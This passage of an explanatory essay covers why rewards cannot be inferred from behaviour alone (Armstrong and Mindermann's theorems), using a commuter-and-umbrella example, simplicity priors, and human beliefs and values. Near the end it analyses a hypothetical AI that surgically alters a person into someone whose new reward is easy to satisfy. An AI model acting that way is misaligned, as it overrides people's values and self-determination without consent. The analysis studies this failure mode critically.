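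An observer who knows the planner can learn a great deal from behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) covers the case of noisy rationality, in which an agent chooses better options more often but makes random errors. If the observer also knows how the environment works and how much the agent discounts the future, the policy determines the reward function up to a change of the form

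$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} h(s')\,P(s' \mid s,a) - h(s)$$

Here $\beta$ is the discount factor, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $h$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. In effect, the change adds a bonus when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. If the states are weather forecasts, carrying an umbrella today doesn't affect tomorrow's state, so the change adds the same amount to carrying one and to going without. The observer can therefore work out exactly how much better one is than the other.

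The agent's beliefs still matter. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the rewards in this family stop being equivalent under different transition probabilities. A helper may therefore choose badly after inferring one of these rewards from a person with false beliefs and using it to plan with true beliefs.

Even when an agent is rational, its behaviour does not always reveal its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an AI that recommends one of two treatments. The observer knows what the AI is trying to maximize, and the AI correctly predicts the effects of both treatments on its present patients. The observer still cannot tell which treatment it will recommend to patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure, because two different internal models fit everything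 the observer has seen and favour different treatments. The observed behaviour does narrow the range for the AI's estimate of one treatment's advantage over the other, from between $-1$ and 1 to between $-0.4$ and 0.8. When the planner is unknown, behaviour alone does not narrow the range of possible rewards at all.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R) = \pi$. To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward function, including $R$.

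The paper calls this proof trivial. A planner that ignores its reward would be strange in a person, but more ordinary planners can produce surprising results too. For example, a commuter who loves getting wet and falsely believes that umbrellas soak the people under them will, by planning perfectly well from that belief, carry an umbrella whenever it rains.

Behaviour rules out many combinations of planner and reward, and it rules out some planners entirely, because a planner that never returns $\pi$ for any reward cannot be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss earlier work in which Owain Evans and colleagues inferred agents' tastes in restaurants while allowing for six possible planners. Evans and colleagues found that either an agent's choices were very noisy or the agent failed to foresee its own temptations. Evidence like this narrows down which rewards can go with which planners,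 but it doesn't determine the reward by itself. The method inferred tastes fairly well, but none of the six planners represented an agent that was trying to do badly.

Armstrong and Mindermann see their theorem as a case of David Hume's claim that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is. In their setting, behaviour corresponds to what is, and the reward to what ought to be. An observer can infer the reward from the behaviour only by assuming something about how people's wants affect what they do.

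### Five explanations of one commuter

Suppose a reliable forecaster announces a 60% chance of rain on some mornings and 15% on others. A commuter carries an umbrella on the 60% mornings and leaves it at home on the 15% mornings.

Suppose the sensible explanation is that this commuter loses 1 by carrying the umbrella and 10 by getting wet, but wrongly thinks the forecaster doubles every figure. When the forecast is 60%, the commuter believes the probability of rain is 0.3, so going without the umbrella has an expected loss of 3 and the commuter carries it. When the forecast is 15%, the expected loss seems to be 0.75, so the commuter goes without. The true expected loss is 1.5, which is 0.5 more than the loss from carrying the umbrella, so leaving it behind is a mistake.

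Four other pairs produce the same policy. The indifferent planner $p_\pi$ returns this policy for any reward, so it can go with a reward function that is zero everywhere. The greedy planner $p_g$ always picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and it goes with $R_\pi$, which gives 1 for doing what the commuter does and 0 for anything else. The remaining two come from minus signs. For any planner $p$, Armstrong and Mindermann define $-p$ as the planner that reverses the reward before using it, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. It follows that

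$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

so reversing both parts of a compatible pair always gives another compatible pair. In the table, the commuter's losses are divided by 10 to fit between $-1$ and 1.

| Pair | What the planner does | Reward at 60% (carry / leave) | Reward at 15% (carry / leave) | When a helper would pack the umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible, $(\dot p, \dot R)$ | Halves the forecast, then picks the better option | −0.1 / −0.6 | −0.1 / −0.15 | Every morning |
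| Indifferent, $(p_\pi, 0)$ | Carries at 60% and not at 15%, whatever the reward | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Makes no difference |
| Greedy, $(p_g, R_\pi)$ | Picks the action with the higher reward | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | At 60% only |
| Anti-greedy, $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ | Picks the action with the lower reward | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | At 15% only |
| Negated sensible, $(-\dot p, -\dot R)$ | Halves the forecast, then picks the worse option | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.1 / 0.15 | Never |

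There are only four rules for packing an umbrella on two kinds of morning, and each is the best way to help under one of these pairs. Which choices count as mistakes also depends on the pair. Under the sensible pair, the commuter makes a small mistake on the 15% mornings. Under the negated pair, leaving the umbrella at home on those mornings is right, and carrying it on the 60% mornings is a mistake of size 5. Every choice is right under the greedy pair and wrong under the anti-greedy pair.

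The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs are degenerate. They reproduce the policy exactly only because someone has copied it into the planner or the reward, and we learn nothing sensible from them about what the commuter wants.

### How badly a helper could do

The usual measure of how badly a helper does is regret. Let $V_R^\pi$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect according to $R$, and let $V_R^*$ be the most that any policy can expect. Then

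$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) = V_R^* - V_R^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the helper's policy, not the commuter's. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every $\pi$, there is a reward function under which the regret of $\pi$ is at least half the greatest regret possible for any policy under any reward function.

The proof compares each reward function with its negative. Reversing the reward reverses the value of every policy, so $V_{-R}^\pi = -V_R^\pi$. Adding the two regrets therefore makes the helper's policy cancel out:

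$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) + \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, -R) = V_R^* + V_{-R}^*$$

The best policy for $-R$ is the worst policy for $R$, so the right-hand side is the gap between the best and worst policies according to $R$. We can choose the $R$ for which this gap is largest. The two regrets add up to the gap, so at least one of them is at least half of it. The commuter's behaviour is compatible with every reward function, so an observer cannot use it to rule out either $R$ or $-R$.

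Suppose the helper packs for two mornings, one with each forecast. Whatever fixed rule the helper follows, some reward function gives $-1$ to each of its choices and 1 to each alternative, for a total regret of 4, the highest any policy could have. A helper who tosses a fair coin each morning can expect a regret of at most 2, so the best protection against the worst case is to ignore everything the commuter does. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar example with two states, where the reward might come from being in either one. No policy does better in the worst case than alternating between them, which loses half of the attainable value.

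The theorem is close to an earlier one in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which is about robots whose reward signals may be faulty. A robot that observes a high reward while standing in a shower cannot tell whether the shower is good or has corrupted the signal, and a high reward for baking cakes would raise the same doubt. The proof again pairs each possible reward with its reverse. The paper then adds assumptions, but weak ones may not be enough. Even if at most two of ten risky states are corrupt, a robot that tries to maximize its expected true reward can lose 0.9 of a possible 1 per step in the long run.

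All these bounds concern the worst case. Someone who assumes that commuters dislike getting wet will usually pack well, because most commuters do. But that assumption has to come from something other than this commuter's behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend choosing the option that performs best under the worst reward still consistent with the evidence. This is a sensible precaution when the evidence has left only a few possible rewards, but when it has excluded none, a helper following this method would toss a coin.

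### Why simplicity does not solve it

Learning from evidence always requires some assumption, and a preference for simple explanations is often enough. Past sunrises fit equally well with the hypothesis that the sun will rise every day for years to come and the hypothesis that it will stop tomorrow. The first is simpler, so people accept it. Perhaps the sensible explanation of the commuter's behavior is also the simplest.

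Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written $K_L$, which is the length of the shortest program that generates an object in a given programming language $L$. An observer who prefers simple explanations can start by giving a pair with complexity $K$ a weight proportional to $2^{-K}$, so each extra bit halves the weight.

Their argument uses six basic operations:

- $f_1(p) = (p, 0)$ attaches the zero reward to a planner.
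- $f_2(R) = (p_g, R)$ attaches the greedy planner to a reward function.
- $f_3(p, R) = p(R)$ runs the planner on the reward function to get a policy.
- $f_4(p, R) = (-p, -R)$ reverses both parts of a pair.
- $f_5(\pi) = p_\pi$ turns a policy into the planner that always returns it.
- $f_6(\pi) = R_\pi$ turns a policy into a reward for following it.

Applying these in the right order turns any compatible pair into each of the degenerate ones. Starting from the commuter's sensible pair, $f_3$ computes when the commuter carries an umbrella, $f_6$ creates a reward for doing exactly that, and $f_2$ adds the greedy planner, which gives the greedy pair. Applying $f_4$ to the greedy pair gives the anti-greedy pair. Applying $f_3$, then $f_5$, then $f_1$ gives the indifferent pair.

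None of this takes much code. The greedy planner, for example, only has to go through the available actions and remember the best one so far. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language "$c$-reasonable" if each of these three sequences of operations, and $f_4$ alone, adds at most $c$ to the complexity of any pair. Whether a given $c$ is small enough is a matter of judgement.

Proposition 7 in their paper is that, in a $c$-reasonable language, each degenerate pair is within $c$ of the simplest compatible pair. Take the simplest compatible pair $(p, R)$, whatever it is. One of the sequences turns it into the indifferent pair, so

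$$K_L(p_\pi, 0) \le K_L(p, R) + c$$

and the same reasoning works for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Proposition 8 is that the complexities of $(p, R)$ and $(-p, -R)$ differ by at most $c$. This follows because $f_4$ turns each into the other.

Proposition 7 shows that degenerate pairs are within $c$ bits of the minimum complexity, but it does not show that the sensible pair is more complex than they are. If $c$ were 100 bits and the sensible pair were the simplest, a degenerate pair could have as little as $2^{-100}$ of the sensible pair's weight, and the observer would be right to ignore the degenerate pair.

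Proposition 8 is harder to avoid. "Picks the better option" is about as short as "picks the worse option", and a reward for staying dry is about as short as a reward for getting wet. An extra minus sign adds some length, so a preference for simplicity might still favour one pair over the other, but which pair is shorter depends on details of the programming language that have nothing to do with the commuter.

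### Is the sensible pair really more complex?

To show that preferring simple explanations misleads an observer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible pair to be much more complex than the simplest one. They conjecture that it is and give three arguments.

The first argument is that a sensible pair contains a huge amount of information about mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A pair that includes this effect as a bias must specify its exact size for each person and product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The indifferent and greedy pairs contain no mistakes, so they need none of this information.

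Second, people disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of gambles on which many people violate Independence, they disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So any pair judged sensible also contains information about whoever judged it. Finally, people have been trying to explain human rationality for thousands of years, and nobody has found a simple method for inferring what people want from their behaviour.

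These arguments vary in strength. The relevant measure is how much the sensible pair adds to the shortest program for a person's behaviour. The pair's total complexity does not show this, because the behaviour is also complex and every compatible pair has to reproduce it. Disagreement about rationality is better evidence that something has to be added. The long search is weak evidence, as Armstrong and Mindermann recognise, because people also searched for a very long time before they found simple laws of planetary motion.

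The commuter is a small example of added information. Someone who loses only 3 by getting wet and believes every forecast would also carry an umbrella at a 60% chance of rain (an expected loss of 1.8 against 1) and leave it at home at 15% (0.45 against 1). This explanation involves no false belief, so it is probably simpler than the true one. An observer who preferred it would conclude that the commuter never makes a mistake, and would leave the umbrella at home on the 15% mornings.

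However, the true explanation might look simpler if we observed the commuter for more than two mornings. If the commuter halved every probability that anyone announced, about trains and illnesses as well as rain, one false belief could replace a long list of odd values. More generally, if human brains contain something like wants and faulty methods of pursuing them, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might represent those parts. Specifying the sensible pair would then take little extra information. If brains have no such parts, someone has to add the division between wants and methods. The theorems do not establish whether brains have these parts.

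The version of the paper submitted to NeurIPS (then called NIPS) gets a formal result by adding an assumption. Let $B$ be the function that gives the size of the person's mistake in every state, according to the sensible pair. The assumption is that the shortest program for the policy and $B$ together is more than $5C$ longer than the shortest program for the policy alone, where $C$ is a constant that covers the cost of the basic operations. One of the three reviewers whose reports were published (NIPS, 2018) called this a strong assumption without a justification and thought the 5 looked contrived. The reviewer added that $C$ might be large, which would make the assumption even stronger and the results less impressive. The reviewer later found the explanation in the authors' reply convincing and raised the paper's score. Still, the formal result depends on the assumption, which comes close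 to restating the conjecture.

### Other languages and other kinds of simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, so someone could make the sensible pair the simplest by designing a language in which a single symbol stands for it. But if the basic operations still had short programs, the complexity of the degenerate pairs would be within $c$ of the sensible pair's. To widen the gap, the designer would have to make those operations require longer programs too. In either case, the designer must know which pair is sensible before writing the language, so the language doesn't help to find it.

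Another idea is to penalize slow programs as well as long ones. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures, which add either the running time or its logarithm to the length of the program. The indifferent pair is still fast because it runs the policy only once. The greedy pair is slower if it runs the whole policy again to find the reward for each available action. It can be nearly as fast if its planner can read the reward function's program, detect that it rewards following a policy, and run that policy once.

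Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward does not help either, since the indifferent pair has a trivial reward and the greedy pair has a trivial planner. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude both pairs. But the observer could then use the indifferent pair on the 60% mornings and the greedy pair on the 15% mornings, which spreads the complexity between planner and reward.

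Machine learning systems usually penalize complexity in other ways, known as regularization. Rohin Shah, introducing a repost of Armstrong's two-button article, pointed out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and only suggests that regularization would fail too. Another NeurIPS reviewer complained that the paper has no experiments with people, and observed that existing methods perform well enough even though nobody expects them to recover the true reward. Performing well enough is a good defence if the goal is to imitate someone, but a helper who uses the greedy pair will never correct the commuter's mistake about the forecaster.

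### Why this differs from ordinary uncertainty in science

A broader objection is that every science has rival theories that fit the same evidence, and scientists manage anyway. Armstrong answers this in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* with the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour general relativity over this theory. General relativity is simpler, but for making predictions the choice doesn't matter in practice, because an engineer who believed in the angels would build the same satellites.

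As with the two theories of gravity, no evidence from behaviour can change the relative probability of two pairs that predict the same behaviour. But acting on one pair can have different results from acting on the other. A comment below the post gives two examples. An AI might conclude that a person drinks coffee only because they cannot wake up without it, and would prefer to drink less. It might also conclude that the person really wants heroin, since they would act as if they wanted it after trying it, and that avoiding it is their mistake. Each conclusion fits the person's behaviour if it is combined with the right planner, but an AI that acted on the second would supply the heroin.

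This reply is mostly convincing, but physicists do more than predict what will happen. They also ask what would have happened under other conditions, and a "law" that just listed every event in history would imply absurd answers. Physicists can often expose such a law by testing it under new conditions. That isn't possible for the commuter, because the policy already covers every condition and all five pairs fit it. Armstrong goes too far when he adds that the simplest explanation of human behaviour is that people are always fully rational. His propositions with Mindermann show only that this explanation is close to the simplest.

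In the comments on the repost, a reader described using a kitchen knife to make a sandwich instead of self-inflicting a stab wound. A negated pair implies that the reader really wanted the wound, so the reader suggested excluding that pair. Armstrong agreed that excluding any particular reward is easy and takes at most one bit of information. But he expected many other unreasonable rewards to be simpler than the right one, and thought that excluding them all would amount to writing out the right one by hand. The reader replied that a single test like this excludes large numbers of bad rewards at once, and doubted that so much work was necessary.

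The impossibility theorems do not decide between them. They apply to a person who might have "any value functions or biases at all", in the words of a summary by FHI, Armstrong's institute. They do not measure how much an observer must assume to do better. Armstrong and Mindermann think people make such assumptions all the time, since people routinely judge one another's wants and mistakes, and their judgments often agree.

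## Why humans may be an easier case than agents in general

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems cover every possible planner, including one that always picks the worst option. Real people vary much less, so someone who wants to help only people can exclude most of those planners and may then be able to infer what people want from what they do.

### The argument for a narrow class

The argument has three premises:

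1. The impossibility results depend on letting the planner be anything at all.
2. A method for helping people has to work only for the planners that people have.
3. If an observer restricts the planners enough, an agent's reward function can become identifiable, which means that the evidence fixes it up to differences that do not matter.

So the impossibility results don't rule out a method that works for people. Such a method may still not exist, because human planners might be too varied, or too hard to describe, for behaviour to reveal the reward.

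Armstrong and Mindermann come close to this argument. They write that their result is "no reason for despair". In their view, noisy rationality assumes too much, because it ignores systematic biases, and a preference for simplicity assumes too little. They hope future work will find a few assumptions somewhere in between that let an observer infer the rest from enough data. But they do not argue that human planners are alike enough for this to work.

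A correct split between beliefs and values could exist for people without anyone being able to find it, and someone could be able to find it without being able to state how. Fluent speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, but most could not write down the rule it breaks. In the same way, people might be good at telling what their friends want and still be unable to write a program that does it.

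### A commuter with one possible flaw

Suppose an observer knows that a commuter is rational except that their probability of rain, $p$, may be wrong. The observer does not know $p$ or the commuter's loss from getting wet, $L$, but does know that carrying an ordinary umbrella is a loss of 1 in any weather, and that rain does not change how much the commuter dislikes a soaking or values a prize.

Seeing this commuter carry an umbrella once shows that $pL > 1$. Since $p$ cannot be more than 1, $L$ must be more than 1, so the commuter dislikes getting wet. We could not infer this from even a lifetime of observation if the planner were unrestricted.

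Watching more ordinary mornings doesn't help distinguish the rain-hater ($p = 0.2$, $L = 10$) from the pessimist ($p = 0.5$, $L = 4$), because both carry an umbrella every time. Other choices are more informative. In each row of this table, someone varies one amount until the commuter switches options.

| Choice | Switching point | Rain-hater | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry an umbrella that costs $c$, or go without | $c = pL$ | 2 | 2 |
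| Pay $c$, or walk through a sprinkler and certainly get wet | $c = L$ | 10 | 4 |
| Take a sure gain of $y$, or a prize worth 10 if it rains | $y = 10p$ | 2 | 5 |

Offering heavier and heavier umbrellas reveals the product $pL$ exactly, but every pair of numbers with that product remains possible. The sprinkler reveals $L$, because the commuter is certain to get wet regardless of $p$, and the bet reveals $p$, because the commuter's dislike of getting wet doesn't affect the choice. Any two of the rows determine both numbers.

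If we widen the class slightly, so that soakings and prizes can matter more in some weather than in other weather, there is again more than one answer. The earlier redescription of the rain-hater, with a 0.5 probability of rain, also fits, because it gives switching points of 2, 10 and 2, as the original does.

A class can also be too narrow. Suppose a third commuter has the rain-hater's $p$ and $L$ but panics when a soaking is certain, and would pay 20 to avoid the sprinkler. An observer who relies on the umbrella and the sprinkler will conclude that $L = 20$ and $p = 0.1$. If the real chance of rain is 0.07, a helper who believes this will pack an umbrella to prevent an expected loss of 1.4, when the true expected loss is 0.7. Adding the bet would show that something is wrong, since it gives $p = 0.2$ and $0.2 \times 20$ is 4, not 2, but it would not show which of the three choices was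 the mistake.

A useful class has to be small enough to give one answer and large enough to include the person. Either condition is easy to meet alone, but it is hard to tell whether any class of human planners meets both.

### Reasons to think people form such a class

People often attribute wants and mistakes to one another, and they often agree. If a commuter walks out into a downpour, swears, goes back and fetches an umbrella, everyone watching will conclude that the commuter had forgotten it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorems apply to human observers as much as to machines, so this agreement needs an explanation. They conclude that people share normative assumptions about what counts as a value or a mistake, which nobody could learn from behaviour alone. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* compares these judgements to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional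 stance", in which we predict something by treating it as a rational agent. People extend this stance to agents that have preferences but pursue them badly.

The agreement among observers is good evidence that people can find a split between beliefs and values in everyday cases. Whether that split is correct depends on the standard used. Observers who share an assumption could all be wrong. But Armstrong and Mindermann call a split reasonable if it fits human judgements about rationality, and a judgement that everyone shared could hardly be mistaken by that standard. The agreement does little to show that anyone can state the method people use. Armstrong and Mindermann compare judging irrationality to social skills, which feel simple to people but are very hard to turn into an algorithm.

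Humans may also be an easier case because they have similar brains and childhoods. Everyone starts out helpless, feels hunger and pain, and learns from other people. Someone trying to understand a stranger can therefore use their own mind as a rough model, and evidence about one person's planner is evidence about another's. If every commuter treated getting soaked as twice as bad when it was certain, an observer could learn this from a few commuters whose values were already known and then correct for it in the others.

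This makes a split easier to find if there is one, but people could have similar brains in which nothing corresponds to a division between beliefs and values. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* argues that human values appear only at a level of description between biology and population statistics, so training a model to predict people well would not by itself locate their values.

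Evolutionary history might also narrow the class of planners. Some biases may have been efficient ways for a brain with limited computing power to cope in the environments where people evolved. If so, an observer could work out which planners evolution was likely to produce. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this seems extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes people's goals roughly amount to reproductive success, which they do not. People use contraception, for example.

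In the discussion below *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Wei Dai tentatively suggests reasons why a division between beliefs and values would arise. One is that it saves computation. When the pessimist hears the forecast, the probability of rain falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the loss from getting wet stays at 4, so only the probability needs updating. If a brain instead stored each outcome's probability together with $Q$, the product of its probability and utility in Jeffrey's framework, updating would take twice the work, because the $Q$ of getting wet would also have to change from $-2$ to $-0.8$.

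This is a reason to expect a split between beliefs and values in any agent that updates probabilities with limited computing power, not just in humans. It applies to humans only if the brain does something like that updating. A habit of taking an umbrella when the sky is grey needs less computation than either method and stores no probability or utility.

Dai also suggests that natural selection favoured shared priors, the probabilities people start with before they see any evidence. If two people have the same prior and trust each other, one can say that the chance of rain is 0.2 and the other can adopt that figure without hearing the evidence behind it. Selection would then have pushed the remaining differences between people into their utilities.

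If Dai is right, the class would be much narrower. Two commuters with the same information would have the same $p$, so any difference in how much inconvenience they would accept to carry an umbrella would come from $L$. But people with much the same information often disagree, even when they trust each other. People who communicate also benefit from persuading others, which could favour beliefs that suit the speaker over accurate ones. Dai's suggestion is plausible as a partial explanation, but an observer could not safely assume that any two people share a prior.

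A commenter on Dai's post gave another evolutionary reason. A creature that revised its goals as easily as its beliefs might lose its interest in food or sex and leave fewer descendants, so selection should protect such goals from revision. That may be true of a few basic drives, but it explains less about the many things people learn to want, such as a quiet street or a fair trial.

### How far human judges agree

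In a 1984 study, the psychologist Joan Miller asked adults and children aged 8, 11 and 15, both Americans and Hindus in India, to explain helpful acts and wrongdoing. Among the older participants, Americans more often cited the character of the person who had acted, and Hindus more often cited the circumstances. The 8- and 11-year-olds in the two countries differed little. Miller attributed the gap to different cultural ideas of what a person is, not to differences in information or ability to reason.

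Other comparisons support the same conclusion. *Culture and cause* found that American and Chinese students attributed social events, but not physical ones, to different causes. It also found that English-language newspapers emphasized character more than Chinese-language newspapers did when explaining the same crimes. In *Other Folks' Theories of Mind and Behavior*, Lillard used reports from many cultures to ask whether the European-American understanding of minds is universal, and what the variation means for theories that people are born with it.

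Armstrong and Mindermann rely on Miller's study, but it is only indirect evidence about how people divide behavior into beliefs and values, because it concerns whether they attribute an act to character or to circumstances. "He is generous" and "his brother needed the money" could both describe a man who wanted to help and knew how. The similarity between the younger children also fits the idea that people start from the same assumptions, but adults would be the ones judging whether a helper had understood them.

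Slovic and Tversky's 1974 experiments with the Allais paradox tested more directly whether people agree about what is a mistake. The paradox involves two choices. In Savage's version, one choice is between \$500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 0.10 chance of \$2,500,000, a 0.89 chance of \$500,000 and a 0.01 chance of nothing. The other is between a 0.11 chance of \$500,000 and a 0.10 chance of \$2,500,000. Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the larger prize in the second. If winning nothing has utility 0, these choices require

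$$0.11\,u(500{,}000) > 0.10\,u(2{,}500{,}000) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.11\,u(500{,}000) < 0.10\,u(2{,}500{,}000)$$

so no utility function fits both. Savage himself chose this way when the economist Maurice Allais presented him with the problem in 1952. He later decided that he had made an error.

Slovic and Tversky gave a version of the problem to 29 people, and about 59% of them chose as Allais expected. Everyone then read an argument for the answer they had not given and chose again. Most people on both sides kept their answers. A second group read and rated the arguments before choosing. They tended to rate the argument for Allais's answer higher, but their choices mostly followed Savage's theory. The samples were small and the money was imaginary. A later repetition used real money and 147 people. After reading the opposing argument, 32 people switched to obeying Savage's axiom and 33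 switched to violating it.

Suppose a commuter would pay far more to reduce the chance of getting wet from 1% to zero than from 11% to 10%. Savage would call this a mistake and attribute it to the commuter's planner, while Allais would call it a reasonable concern for certainty and attribute it to the commuter's values. A helper has to know which it is before deciding whether to talk the commuter out of it. Asking may not settle this, since the commuter's answer could depend on which argument they heard last. Armstrong and Mindermann add that the order of questions also affects how people assess their own values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

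But Allais designed his problem to divide people who had thought hard about rationality. People don't disagree in this way about absurd splits, so shared judgements can rule those out even if they leave the line between a mistake and an unusual taste unclear. How much the unclear cases matter depends on the decision. A rough estimate of $L$ is usually good enough for packing a bag, but a doctor deciding whether a patient's refusal of treatment is a mistake needs a much better one.

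### Whether people have separate beliefs and values at all

*Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, disputes the assumption that people have separate beliefs and values to find. It proposes that values, beliefs and ways of deciding are entangled from the start, so that changing one can change the others. The usual picture gives a person a model of the world, a set of values and a way of using both to choose, and treats biases as noise. The paper argues that this picture is suspect because it needs another correction for each of the many known biases.

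In the essay's example, a man has an idea for a tool, and a colleague asks whether anyone would use it and whether building it is worth the time. The man's idea combines beliefs about the tool's usefulness with a liking for the idea because it is his. He can separate the two, but it takes effort and may feel bad. Even then, his new, clearer beliefs and values cover only this subject and may conflict with whatever drives the rest of his behaviour.

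A long list of corrections is only weak evidence against a theory, since engineers correct for friction and air resistance without giving up on mechanics. To be a better theory, the entangled picture would have to predict which beliefs resist evidence and by how much, and the essay makes no such predictions. But the essay's account of effort matters for the narrow-class argument. If people sometimes create the split between their beliefs and values by reflecting, there may be no split to find until they have reflected, and different ways of prompting them to reflect could produce different splits.

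Motivated reasoning, in which what people want affects what they believe, is the most familiar kind of entanglement. Conjecture describes people whose first reaction to evidence against their political values is to deny it or examine it unusually hard. Suppose, similarly, that a commuter with $L = 10$ accepts a forecast of 0.2 when the umbrella is light, but believes in rain less as the umbrella gets heavier, so that $p = 0.2/c$. This commuter stops carrying the umbrella when $c = 2/c$, or at about $c = 1.41$. Because the heavier umbrellas used to measure the belief also change it, an observer who learns $L$ from the sprinkler will conclude that $p$ is about 0.14, although it is 0.2 on an ordinary morning, when $c = 1$.

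Motivated reasoning makes a split harder to find, but it is not clearly evidence that no split exists. We can say that the commuter's dislike of heavy umbrellas distorts their view of the weather only if we treat the dislike and the view as different things.

Some theories of the brain further blur the difference between beliefs and values. According to predictive processing, the brain works by reducing the errors in its own predictions, and acting is one way to make a prediction come true, so a want looks much like an expectation. A commenter on *Multi-agent minds and AI alignment* doubted that this raises a new problem for inferring values, because the rotation of probabilities and utilities in Jeffrey's framework already shows a large one in ordinary expected utility theory. That is fair for inferring values from choices, but avoiding this problem by looking at how the brain stores beliefs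 would be harder if it stores wants in the same form.

Another commenter on Dai's post mentioned the philosopher Paul Churchland, who goes further still. His "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes" (1981) treats everyday talk about beliefs and desires as a theory, "folk psychology", and a poor one. It explains little about sleep, memory or mental illness, and Churchland thought it had hardly improved since ancient Greece. He expected neuroscience to replace it, as chemistry replaced the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston.

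If Churchland is right, no states in the commuter's brain are beliefs about rain or desires to stay dry. The usual reply is that folk psychology predicts people's behavior well. If you know that a friend wants to catch the 8:15 train and believes it leaves from platform 2, you can usually predict where the friend will be at 8:10. This success doesn't prove that beliefs and desires are real states, but it suggests that separating them could remain useful for interpreting the whole person even if neuroscientists never found them in the brain.

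A helper can also rely less on separating a person's beliefs from their values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. A good assistant might tell the pessimist about the forecast and let them decide. It would not need to estimate $L$, but it would still have to judge which facts the pessimist is missing and would want to hear.

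### People who change

The second premise was that a method has to work only for the planners people have. People today already differ a good deal, since they include small children and people with dementia. Future people might have brain implants or altered genes, or run as software copied from a brain. The more their brains differ from ours, the less an observer could infer about their planners from a shared design and evolutionary history. Dai's point about saving computation might still apply to them, since it does not depend on human biology.

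Change is a more serious problem when the helper causes it. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI that can leave a person alone or alter them, for example by brain surgery, so that they start to pursue a new reward function $R^a$ perfectly. As with button X in Armstrong's two-button example, we cannot tell from the person's behaviour whether they now want what $R^a$ rewards, or still want what the original reward function $R$ rewards and are forced to act against it.

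Most people would accept the second explanation, but an AI that gives the first even a small probability $\epsilon$ may prefer to operate. The expected value of operating is

$$\epsilon V_{R^a}^* + (1-\epsilon) V_R^{\pi^a}$$

where $V_{R^a}^*$ is how well the altered person does by the new reward, and $V_R^{\pi^a}$ is how well the same life goes by the old one. The AI chooses $R^a$, so it can pick something very easy to satisfy. Suppose that the person's life is worth 10 by the old reward if the AI leaves them alone. After the operation it would be worth 9 by the old reward and 200 by the new one. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, operating has an expected value of $2 + 8.91 = 10.91$, and the AI operates.

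Armstrong and Mindermann suggest detecting such cases through regret. They say an AI overrides someone's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their own policy does badly by that reward. This definition counts the surgery as an override, provided the AI has the right $R$. But they acknowledge that it has no natural zero point, so an AI also overrides people if it fails to make them perfectly rational. By this standard, an AI overrides a forgetful commuter by leaving them alone, but not by operating to cure the forgetfulness. They add that their model does not yet include ideas such as mental integrity or self-determination. An AI that can change people would need some such idea, because otherwise it could make its task easier by turning them into people whose values are easy to infer and satisfy.

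## Choosing assumptions that rule out absurd answers

An observer cannot tell what a person wants from behaviour alone, and so has to choose some of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Philosophers proposed several of these assumptions decades earlier, while trying to explain how anyone could understand a speaker of an unknown language.

A good test of each proposal is the commuter who carries an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60% and leaves it at home when the chance is 15%. The sensible explanation is that the commuter loses 10 by getting wet and wrongly halves every forecast. Four other explanations are absurd. In the indifferent explanation, the commuter wants nothing; in the greedy one, they want to do exactly what they do; in the anti-greedy one, they want to do the opposite and always fail; and in the negated one, they like getting wet and always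 pick the worse option. The trusting explanation, that the commuter believes every forecast and loses only 3 by getting wet, is reasonable but false.

### Charity

Kurt says "Es regnet". To work out what he means, an interpreter needs to know what he believes, but most of the evidence about his beliefs comes from what he says. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, Davidson proposed holding belief steady while studying meaning. The interpreter assumes that most of what Kurt believes is true, as far as the interpreter can tell. If Kurt accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining and rejects it when it is dry, the sentence probably means that it is raining.

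This assumption is called the principle of charity. Siantonas (2023) traces the term to the philosopher N. L. Wilson, who applied the principle only to names. In Wilson's example, Charles says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to a point of Latin grammar and married Boudica. No one fits all five statements, so Wilson takes "Caesar" to refer to whoever makes the most of them true.

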